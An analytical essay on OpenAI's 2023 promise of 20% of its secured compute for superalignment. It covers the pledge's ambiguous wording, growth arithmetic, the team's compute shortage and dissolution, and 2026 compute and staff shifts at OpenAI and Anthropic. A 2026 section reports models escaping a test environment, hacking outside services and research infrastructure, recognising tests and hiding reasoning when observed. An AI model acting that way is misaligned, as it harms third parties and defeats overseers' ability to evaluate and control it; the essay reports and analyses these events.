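On 5 July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher and run it on a huge scale, and Jan Leike took the promise as assurance that the compute would be there. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the promise could amount to anything from 0.5% to 20% of what the company used over four years, depending on how one interprets the promise's wording.

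### The announcement

OpenAI made the promise twice in the same post. In the opening paragraph, it introduced a new team and dedicated 20% of its secured compute to "this effort", which sounds as if the team would get all of it. Further down, it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem of superintelligence alignment "over the next four years". It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", but expected many teams to contribute to everything from developing new methods to scaling them up for deployment.

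The compute was therefore meant for work on alignment, though the new team had the main claim to it. When the 80,000 Hours host suggested that the team might have more compute per person than almost anyone, Leike said this was the wrong way to think about it. He said his team might develop a method, and another team that was good at scaling things up might then use much of the compute.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and board member, led the team with Leike and made superintelligence alignment his main research focus. The team had about 20 people that summer. Leike expected it to have about 30 by the end of the year and thought it unlikely to ever exceed 100.

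On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked Leike why OpenAI had chosen 20% rather than 5% or 80%. Leike said the number had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious. A much larger number could have made people doubt that the company would keep its word, since it also needed compute to train leading models. He didn't know how much compute alignment would need. It might be much less than 20%, or so much that the team would have to ask for more. Like the four-year deadline, the figure was a judgement about what was ambitious and believable, rather than an estimate of what the work required.

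### Praise and doubt

The size of the promise surprised many people who worried about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, called it a real and meaningful commitment, far above anyone's expectations, though he was deeply sceptical of the plan to have AI do the research. Leike wrote on Twitter that the pledge was the largest investment in alignment ever made, and probably more than humanity had already spent on alignment research. Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur, pointed out that OpenAI had voluntarily set a standard that people could later accuse it of missing.

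Others argued about whether the promise showed that OpenAI was sincere. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, thought that committing such a specific amount of resources was a strong signal that it was. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed because better control over a model's behaviour also makes the model easier to sell, so a company might spend the same money for commercial reasons. He was willing to bet that most of the team's work would be useful for products fairly soon. Leike replied that some of it would be, such as using AI to help people judge AI, but that most of it, including interpretability, probably wouldn't. Ladish accepted that the signal would be weak if OpenAI merely did more RLHF under a new name.

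Some critics thought more compute would not fix the plan. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, warned that the first human-level AI could run amok before anyone got it to solve safety problems, according to the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT maker's mission to prevent AI from 'going rogue'*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought nobody could simply "solve" alignment, in four years or any other period, because it would take continuous refinement, as making turbojets reliable does. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* advised readers to be sceptical of the whole effort.

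The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted OpenAI to commit to abandoning capabilities research if it hadn't solved alignment within the four years. OpenAI made no such commitment in the announcement. Leike told Filan that if the team missed its goal, it would have to tell the public, and the next step would depend on the state of the world then.

Accounts of the pledge often left out the words "secured to date". The South China Morning Post ran a Reuters report with a headline about the project using "a fifth of OpenAI's compute power". A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* both put the team's share at 20% of OpenAI's compute. The introduction to Leike's interview with 80,000 Hours put it at "over 20%". Even Nat McAleese, a member of the team, wrote of "20% of all of OpenAI's compute".

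These versions were accurate enough for July 2023, apart from the word "over" and the claim that all the compute was for one team. But they suggest that OpenAI would keep giving the same share as it grew, which it hadn't promised. Mowshowitz noticed the difference at once, as did a listener who asked 80,000 Hours whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than in alignment.

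Leike answered that one should compare the promise with other investments in alignment, not with capabilities. He said OpenAI was increasing its own alignment compute by much more than a factor of three, and that nobody had forced it to. That is a fair answer to whether more alignment research will get done, but not to the listener's question of whether alignment would keep up with capabilities.

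### What the wording left open

Leike told both interviewers that "secured" covered all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time plus what it had already ordered. This makes the promise larger than a fifth of the chips then running. But OpenAI didn't publish the total, so nobody outside the company could work out what 20% of it was.

It was also unclear whether 20% was a yearly figure or a total. One of the people who spoke to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article in Fortune, said there were never clear metrics for calculating the amount. According to this person, nobody told the team which of these OpenAI meant:

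- 20% each year for four years
- 5% a year for four years
- perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years, and most of the commitment in the fourth

The confusion is partly about units. Suppose a company with 100 chips pledges a fifth of its compute over four years. If it means a fifth of its chips, alignment gets 20 chips for four years, or 80 chip-years. If it means a fifth of the 100 chip-years that those chips supply in one year, alignment gets 20 chip-years, or five chips for four years. The wording of the pledge allows both readings, but the first seems more natural, because people usually describe secured compute as a quantity of machines, and few would expect a promise of a fifth of the machines to mean a twentieth of them.

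It might have been sensible to provide a little compute at first and more later. Leike's team had no method ready to run at scale and still had to work out how to use the compute well, and the automated researcher, which would use the most, was not due for about three years. But if most of the compute arrives in the fourth year, outsiders can't tell until 2026 or 2027 whether OpenAI is keeping its promise. The early researchers also need enough compute to find methods worth scaling up.

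OpenAI also didn't define which work counted toward the 20%. Ordinary safety training for ChatGPT presumably didn't, since the new team's work was to be additional to existing safety work. But methods for supervising superintelligence can also improve products. If OpenAI's product teams used such a method to train the next ChatGPT, the company could say they were scaling it up for deployment, as it had foreseen in the announcement, and count the training run toward the 20%. A critic could call the same run product development, and the announcement's wording supports both readings.

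Finally, OpenAI named nobody to measure the compute and set no dates for reporting it. OpenAI wrote in a footnote to the announcement that solving the alignment problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had done so. It set no equivalent test for the 20%, although counting chip-hours is much easier than proving alignment.

### A fixed amount and a growing company

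An example shows how much the readings differ. Let S be the compute OpenAI would use in a year if it ran everything it had secured by July 2023. If it uses S in the first year and triples its use each year after that, it uses 40S over the four years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute used | S | 3S | 9S | 27S | 40S | 100% |
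| 20% of S every year | 0.2S | 0.2S | 0.2S | 0.2S | 0.8S | 2% |
| 5% of S every year | 0.05S | 0.05S | 0.05S | 0.05S | 0.2S | 0.5% |
| 2% of S for three years, then the rest | 0.02S | 0.02S | 0.02S | 0.14S | 0.2S | 0.5% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 0.2S | 0.6S | 1.8S | 5.4S | 8S | 20% |

The last row is what many people took the promise to mean. Over the four years, it comes to ten times as much compute as 20% of S every year and 40 times as much as 5% of S every year. It is the same as 20% of S in the first year, so people who confused the two in July 2023 were not yet wrong about the number of chips, but by the fourth year it is 27 times as large.

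A fixed amount shrinks as a share because the total grows and the amount does not. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, then in year n

alignment's share = 20% ÷ g^(n − 1)

With g = 3, the share is 20% in the first year, 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. The average is only 2% because most of the four years' compute comes in the fourth year, when the share is lowest.

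The result is sensitive to the growth rate:

| Growth in compute each year | 20% of S every year, as a share of four years' compute | 5% of S every year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| Twofold | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Threefold | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Fourfold | 0.9% | 0.2% |

OpenAI's actual growth has been closer to the bottom row. The power capacity of its data centres roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing power grew faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase, whereas tripling each year would have given a ninefold increase.

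These estimates are uncertain, though probably not enough to change the conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million for the end of 2025. A separate method in the same document, based on OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending, gave a higher figure for the end of 2024, about 506,000, but nearly the same one for the end of 2025, about 1.64 million. The choice of method therefore affects which year had faster growth much more than it affects total growth over the two years.

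The four years run until July 2027. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold again that year. OpenAI forecast a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, which would mean that its power capacity was growing somewhat more slowly than before, but still very fast. On any of these figures, a fifth of the compute secured in 2023 comes to around 1 or 2% of the compute OpenAI will have used by the deadline.

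### How many chips?

OpenAI has never published how much compute it had secured by July 2023. The best available stand-in is the 103,000 H100-equivalents it had at the end of that year, since chips on order in July could have arrived by then. At $2 per chip-hour, the readings come to roughly this:

| Reading | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
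| 20% of secured compute every year | 20,600 | 1.2% | $1.4 billion over four years |
| 5% of secured compute every year | 5,150 | 0.3% | $360 million over four years |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 349,000 at the end of 2025 | 20% | $3.2 billion in 2025 alone |

The last cost is a fifth of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on rented compute in 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A fifth of that would be $10 billion, seven times what the first reading would cost over the entire four years.

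The first two rows could be much too low if OpenAI had ordered chips further in advance. If by July 2023 it had already contracted for all the chips it would be using at the end of 2024, a fifth of them would be about 77,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $5.4 billion if they all ran for four years. The estimate depends almost as much on the meaning of "purchase orders" as on the choice between 20% a year and 5% a year, and only OpenAI knows what it had ordered.

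However the promise is interpreted, it was large by Leike's preferred comparison. Even $360 million is about ten times the UK's whole Alignment Project. Spread evenly over four years, it would give a team of 25 about $3.6 million of compute per person per year, close to the $4 million that Anthropic's safety staff may each have now. As a share of OpenAI's compute, however, the promise was large only at the beginning, unless the company meant the amount to grow.

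It was reasonable to promise a fixed amount, because OpenAI knew how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and could plan around losing a fifth of it, whereas a fifth of all future compute was an open-ended commitment. When Filan asked whether the proportion would stay roughly the same as new compute arrived, Leike said it depended on how things went. He was fairly confident that a team with a good plan for using more compute could get it. Keeping the share near 20% would therefore have required new decisions by OpenAI's leaders, while every other team also wanted more chips.

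## What did the team receive, and why did the pledge fail?

The Superalignment team lasted a little over ten months. Six unnamed people who knew its work told Kahn for a 2024 Fortune article that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI later replied that the pledge covered safety work across the whole company, and that it was keeping the pledge. Neither side has published how much compute the team received.

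### From the board crisis to the end of the team

In October 2023 Ilya Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that his new focus was preventing a superintelligence from going rogue, according to Fortune (2023). On 17 November he and other members of OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Sutskever gave Altman the news.

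OpenAI's staff rebelled. Three days later Sutskever said he deeply regretted his role and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Altman got his job back, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work at the company. Some reports had him still leading the Superalignment team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this, saying he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. The team therefore had only one working leader, Jan Leike, for its last six months.

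Both men left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, the same week the company presented its new flagship model, GPT-4o (Fortune, 2024). On 17 May, the day after his last day at work, Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time and had reached "a breaking point". He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In recent months, he said, his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024).

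The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research, according to Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members that it was reassigning them within the company. This affected more than the new recruits, since Leike had said at the launch that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

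### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

OpenAI allocated compute to its research teams through a budget that it reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond their budget. Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team got far less than 20% in the regular budget and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

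The pledge was hard to enforce because it covered four years, while OpenAI set budgets quarterly and never told the team how much it was due in any quarter. Managers who gave alignment very little in one quarter could always assume that a later budget would make up the difference. The team lasted only about three and a half of the 16 quarters.

The evidence for the shortage is fairly good, though most of it is anonymous. Six people agreed on the main claim, and Leike confirmed part of it under his own name. heise's *AGI* relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, but TechCrunch and Fortune may have spoken to some of the same people. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity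 if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision, was embarrassed by it and had never used it. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell which of them had seen the budget.

Their claim that the team never came close to 20% would also be true if the team had received 5% a year, or 1 or 2%, the smaller amounts that one source thought OpenAI might have meant. The table estimates how much compute the team would have received under each reading of the pledge in the 317 days between the announcement and 17 May 2024. It again counts the 103,000 H100-equivalents of late 2023 as the compute OpenAI had secured, and uses the low estimate of 11 million chip-hours for training GPT-4o.

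| Reading of the pledge | H100-equivalents | Chip-hours by 17 May 2024 | GPT-4o-sized training runs | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,600 | 157 million | 14 | $313 million |
| 5% every year | 5,150 | 39 million | 3.6 | $78 million |
| 1 to 2% at first, most of it in year four | 1,030 to 2,060 | 8 to 16 million | 0.7 to 1.4 | $16 million to $31 million |

If the sources are right, OpenAI did not give the team what most people thought it had promised. The sources don't show that OpenAI fell short of what the bottom two rows describe.

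Even the bottom row comes to between $600,000 and $1.3 million of compute for each of 25 people, about as much as the UK's Alignment Project gives an entire team. The total would pay for thousands of small experiments, but only about one training run the size of GPT-4o's, with little or nothing left for a comparison run. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn doesn't describe those ideas, but any that the team had to test from the start of a large model's training would have been very hard to pursue on that budget.

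The refused flex requests may be more revealing than the missing 20%. A small budget could have been reasonable while the team was still looking for methods, but researchers made flex requests when they had a specific project in mind and wanted chips for it within weeks.

### OpenAI's answer

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, world-class security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read this as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on working out in theory how to make later, more powerful models safe. The parts of the reply that Kahn quotes don't mention the 20%.

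On 22 July 2024 five U.S. senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman 12 questions about safety and the treatment of employees. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research. They wanted to know what steps it was taking if so, or what percentage it was dedicating if not.

This wording made it easy for OpenAI to avoid giving a number. The senators asked for the real percentage only if the answer was no, and OpenAI answered yes. The senators also left out the words "secured to date", so they asked about a larger promise than OpenAI had made.

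Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of July that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not for one team, and that the company continued to uphold it. His letter specified that the 20% applied to computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* omitted that restriction and described the commitment as 20% of the company's computing resources. Altman also omitted it from a post on 1 August, which NDTV reproduced.

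| | Announcement, July 2023 | Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much | 20% | At least 20% | At least 20% |
| Of what | Compute "secured to date" | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | "The computing resources" |
| For what | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety | Safety efforts |
| Who would use it | The Superalignment team and many others | Teams across the company | Teams across "the entire company" |
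| Over what period | Four years | Several years | Not stated |

OpenAI has a point about who was to use the compute, since the 2023 announcement expected many teams to contribute. A critic who had called Kwon's answer gaslighting later conceded that the compute was for superintelligence alignment, not a particular team. The critic still thought OpenAI had violated the spirit of the promise by refusing the team compute without any plan for when it would get more.

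The change of purpose is harder to defend. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged the 20% to superintelligence alignment, and listed its work on misuse, disinformation, bias and addiction separately. A filter that stops ChatGPT from helping a fraudster could count towards the promise in Kwon's letter, but not towards the July 2023 pledge.

### A promise that growth could fulfil

The broader purpose makes the promise much easier to keep, because OpenAI's compute has grown so quickly. On the most generous fixed reading, it owed 20,600 H100-equivalents for four years, or about 82,000 chip-years. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold in 2026, from 1.74 million H100-equivalents to about 7 million. With steady growth, the average for the year would be about 3.8 million. Anthropic's safety work took roughly 4% of its total compute in its sample week. If safety work took the same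 share at OpenAI, it would use

3.8 million × 4% ≈ 150,000 chip-years

in 2026 alone, nearly twice the whole four-year promise. Even a share of 2.2% would be enough.

This calculation is rough because it applies one company's figure for a single week to another company for a year. The pledge could also be nearly four times as large if OpenAI had ordered its chips much further ahead, in which case safety work in 2026 would cover only about half of it.

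Still, OpenAI could quite possibly keep the promise in Kwon's letter through ordinary safety work such as content filters and monitoring, without running any experiments on aligning superintelligence. Kwon's statement that OpenAI was upholding the commitment may therefore be true, but it reveals little about the work that the 2023 announcement described.

OpenAI appears to have published no evidence that it has fulfilled the pledge, on any reading of it. It hasn't disclosed how much compute it has counted towards the 20% or which teams used it, and it could still say that most of the compute is to come. Publishing the amount counted, its total compute in July 2023 and a short description of the work included would settle most of the dispute. It's difficult to see what a competitor could learn from how much compute OpenAI had more than three years ago.

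### Why did the team run short?

The undefined terms made it easier to give the team very little, because a manager could refuse a request without openly breaking the promise, and the team couldn't point to an amount it was owed. The announcement listed Leike and Sutskever as its authors, so the vague wording can't be blamed only on executives who wanted a way out. Vague terms also don't explain why anyone refused the requests, since OpenAI's leaders could have given the team more chips under any definition.

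A better explanation for the refusals is that other teams wanted the same chips. Keeping 20,600 H100-equivalents for alignment would have cost about $360 million a year, not much less than the cost of the final training run for GPT-4.5. The managers who set the budget faced that cost every quarter, while the benefit of aligning superintelligence was years away and might never show up in a product.

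The team probably lost more chips to other researchers than to ChatGPT's users, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent far more on compute for research and training in 2024 than on serving customers. Leike's phrase about "shiny products" suggests that the chips went to users, but his complaint about priorities could be right either way, because much of the research was meant to produce better products.

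Kahn's sources don't give a refusal rate for any team, so it is unclear whether OpenAI refused the Superalignment team's flex requests mainly because chips were scarce or because alignment had a low priority. The refusals would be evidence of low priority if OpenAI refused that team much more often than the teams improving its models, and mainly of scarcity if it refused most requests from everyone. Scarcity would not excuse OpenAI entirely, though, because the purpose of reserving a fifth of the compute was to protect alignment from competition for chips.

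Five of Kahn's sources said that access to compute got worse after the board crisis. They thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute, and that the team lost this influence when he stopped coming to work. Leike's complaint about "the past few months" fits this timing. Later testimony suggests that the team's position was fragile from the beginning. In May 2026 Sutskever told a court that he had been thinking about taking action to remove Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He was therefore considering it when OpenAI announced the team, whose budget depended on a company that Altman ran.

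The sixth source disagreed about the timing and said the team had compute problems from the start. If so, the loss of Sutskever can't be the main cause, because the team was already short of compute when he was its co-leader, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member. The other five sources' account also suggests this, since they said the team never came close to 20%, which would include the four and a half months before the crisis. Sutskever's absence may well explain why the shortage got worse.

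OpenAI's leaders may also have valued the research less than Leike did. Altman and Brockman wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Someone who believes that carefully testing current models is the best way to make future ones safe could sensibly refuse chips to a more speculative project, and could sincerely regard safety testing across the company as a fair use of the 20%. This explains Kwon's broad interpretation better than a shortage of chips does.

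It is weaker as an explanation of the original shortage. Altman and Brockman described their approach only after the team had ended, when they needed to defend the company. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet". The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI's leaders changed their minds or were never as convinced as Leike and Sutskever.

The evidence best supports the explanation that the pledge failed because the team had to compete for chips and the promise was too vague for it to enforce. That could have caused a shortage from the first quarter onwards, even if the promise was made in good faith. The loss of Sutskever probably made the shortage worse. The disagreement about research probably mattered most at the end, when OpenAI could have appointed new leaders for the team but chose to break it up.

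### What came out in court

Sutskever testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI's main early funder, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Several people who knew about OpenAI's safety work testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, but press accounts of their testimony include no figure for the Superalignment team's compute.

The subject was at most a side issue at the trial. ABC News reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, warned the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

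The most relevant witness was Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her years there. Under cross-examination, she agreed that developing commercial AI products took computing power, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her testimony supports Leike's account of the company's priorities but doesn't show how it divided its chips. Piedmont Exedra also reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, but OpenAI had already disbanded it in May.

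Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, said that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. This matches the larger of the two public headcounts, and Kolter's description explains much of the gap between them. The 200 include an alignment team, but also people who build guardrails, run evaluations, write the rules for how models should behave and investigate problems. Kolter also said that other teams were now doing some of the research that the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams used to do. He may be right, but "some" could mean most of it or very little.

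KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. The verdict concerned Musk's claims about the company's mission, not whether OpenAI had kept its promise about compute.

### Where the people and the research went

The only result Kahn mentions from the team is its December 2023 paper, in which a weak model supervised a stronger one. Leike moved to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, where he and his colleagues gave the same kind of problem to nine copies of Claude in 2026. That work is the clearest continuation of the team's research.

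Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. In an October 2025 deposition for the Musk case, he said he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He may have had other reasons too, but his departure is not good evidence about the team's compute. Leike's departure is much better evidence, because he complained about compute as he left.

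Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers, from various teams, who had left in the months before his article. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. A former researcher told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on AGI safety had left by August 2024. This is one person's count, and some turnover is normal in a field where rivals compete for the same few people. But losing that many people would have slowed the research even if OpenAI had kept the team and given it all the chips it wanted.

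OpenAI kept reorganising this work. It dissolved the AGI Readiness team at the end of 2024, and Campbell left because she saw no other job there that would let her focus on the same questions. In September 2024, Altman had announced a mission alignment team to promote the company's stated mission that AGI should benefit everyone. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist".

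## How did AI companies divide compute and staff in 2026, and can outsiders check it?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training in 2026 and gave safety work more people or earlier access to chips. Neither appears to have published how much compute safety received as a result. The clearest public measurement, Anthropic's 6% of AI research compute, covers one week in July, before the company made its changes. OpenAI did publish a record showing that when a new safety rule restricted work on one model, researchers used most of the chips on other models.

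### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 July, after finding that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs relied on. It soon restored the service with tighter restrictions, but the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

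OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI said in its policy newsletter that it had not paused all research, training or products.

Many jobs involving Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure computing environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs first. That is a big change from 2024, when managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra chips. But we don't know from this order how many chips the safety and alignment jobs got. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't quantify either.

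OpenAI moved 5 to 10% of compute to safety, according to a figure attributed to its research chief, Mark Chen. The figure is unconfirmed and appears in neither of the company's posts about the slowdown. Even if it is right, readers need to know what total it is a percentage of. If research uses half of OpenAI's compute, as it did in 2025, 5% of research compute is 2.5% of the company's total.

The pause was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after finding signs that the model might have critical hacking ability. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI went ahead even though researchers who tested Astra had told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Astra recognised about half the tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.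 This resembles the situation Leike imagined in 2023, in which a company has a valuable model, inconclusive tests and experts who want more time.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, had thought in August that OpenAI's effort looked genuine. He said how long it lasted and how strong it was would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify, The Next Web reported.

### Where the chips went

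On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra to its more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculated that the rise offset about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI didn't publish the number of chips, but these three percentages are enough to work out Astra's share of them. Call that share *a*, measured just before the restriction. The rise in other models' compute equals 85% of the fall in Astra's, so

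0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a

a = 0.172 ÷ (0.172 + 0.503) ≈ 0.255

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI analysed. The change in the total is

0.172 × 0.745 − 0.592 × 0.255 ≈ −0.023

or a fall of about 2%.

| Share of the earlier total | Before the restriction | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5% | 10.4% |
| Other models | 74.5% | 87.3% |
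| All analysed compute | 100% | 97.7% |

Since "about 85%" is rounded, the result could be slightly different. If the true offset were 80%, Astra's share would be 27% and the total would have fallen by 3.2%. If it were 90%, Astra's share would be 24% and the total would have fallen by 1.4%.

The data cover one week and only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, and the starting point was unusual. Astra's allocation had already fallen after 20 July, and OpenAI says most of the Astra compute between then and 6 August went to runs that tested new safety and security measures. So the restriction may have displaced some safety testing, and the jobs that took over the chips may have included less safety work than those they replaced. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the compute in either set of jobs went to safety work.

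The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that OpenAI's restriction on Astra hardly changed total compute, even though the company wanted the restriction to work. That is a fair warning for anyone who hopes such rules will slow AI research as a whole. But OpenAI restricted Astra to keep a possibly dangerous model in a secure place, and it may have succeeded.

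The shutdown on 20 July had a much larger effect on total compute because it affected a service that many training runs shared. A rule that covers one model leaves researchers free to work on others, so slowing research overall requires limiting research compute overall. The AI Futures Project prefers such limits to blocking particular models.

Under either kind of rule, alignment gets more compute only if someone assigns it. If a company has 100 units of research compute, with 6 for safety and 94 for capabilities, and a new restriction frees 15 of the capabilities units, safety still has 6 until someone assigns it more.

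| What happens to the 15 units | Safety | Capabilities | Safety units per 100 capabilities units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 6 | 94 | 6.4 |
| 85% go to other capabilities work, the rest stay idle | 6 | 91.8 | 6.5 |
| All stay idle | 6 | 79 | 7.6 |
| Half go to safety, half to capabilities | 13.5 | 86.5 | 15.6 |
| All go to safety | 21 | 79 | 26.6 |

The company pays for the chips either way, but giving them all to safety quadruples the ratio of safety to capabilities, while leaving them all idle raises it by only 19%.

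A safety team might struggle to use 3.5 times its normal compute at a week's notice. With the same number of people, equal weights for labour and compute, and an elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 1, its output would rise by 56 to 87%. The gain would probably be smaller at first, unless the team already had experiments waiting for chips.

### Anthropic delays a model and moves staff

In August, while OpenAI was pausing, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough to continue, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. A month later, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical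 levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if the work isn't good enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

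Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following them.

If "dozens" means at least 25, at least 125 people have moved or are moving. The narrower of the two public headcounts put Anthropic's safety staff at 40 in 2025, so adding 125 people would roughly quadruple it. The broader one put the combined safety staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind at about 170, and 125 would be nearly three-quarters of that. Moving senior people also helps with the shortage of experienced research leads, although a good pretraining engineer may need months to learn to judge alignment experiments well.

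Alignment research will probably gain far fewer than 125 people, because security and misuse prevention will take some of them, perhaps most. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, is building restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, and plans to replace outside suppliers' software with its own. This work is useful, and Christiano would say a company needs it before it can safely slow down, but it doesn't show how to align a superintelligence.

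Even if all 125 did alignment research, six weeks of their time would come to about 14 researcher-years, compared with 125 for a full year. Using the illustrative range of 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years needed to solve alignment, with 10,000 already done, the full year would add about 0.14 percentage points to the chance of solving it. The transfer therefore matters far more if it lasts. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

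The press accounts give no figure for any compute that moved with the staff. Doubling a team's staff without adding compute raises its output by perhaps 33 to 41%.

### What six weeks achieves

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and it is longer than the one month people typically expected in Kokotajlo's show of hands.

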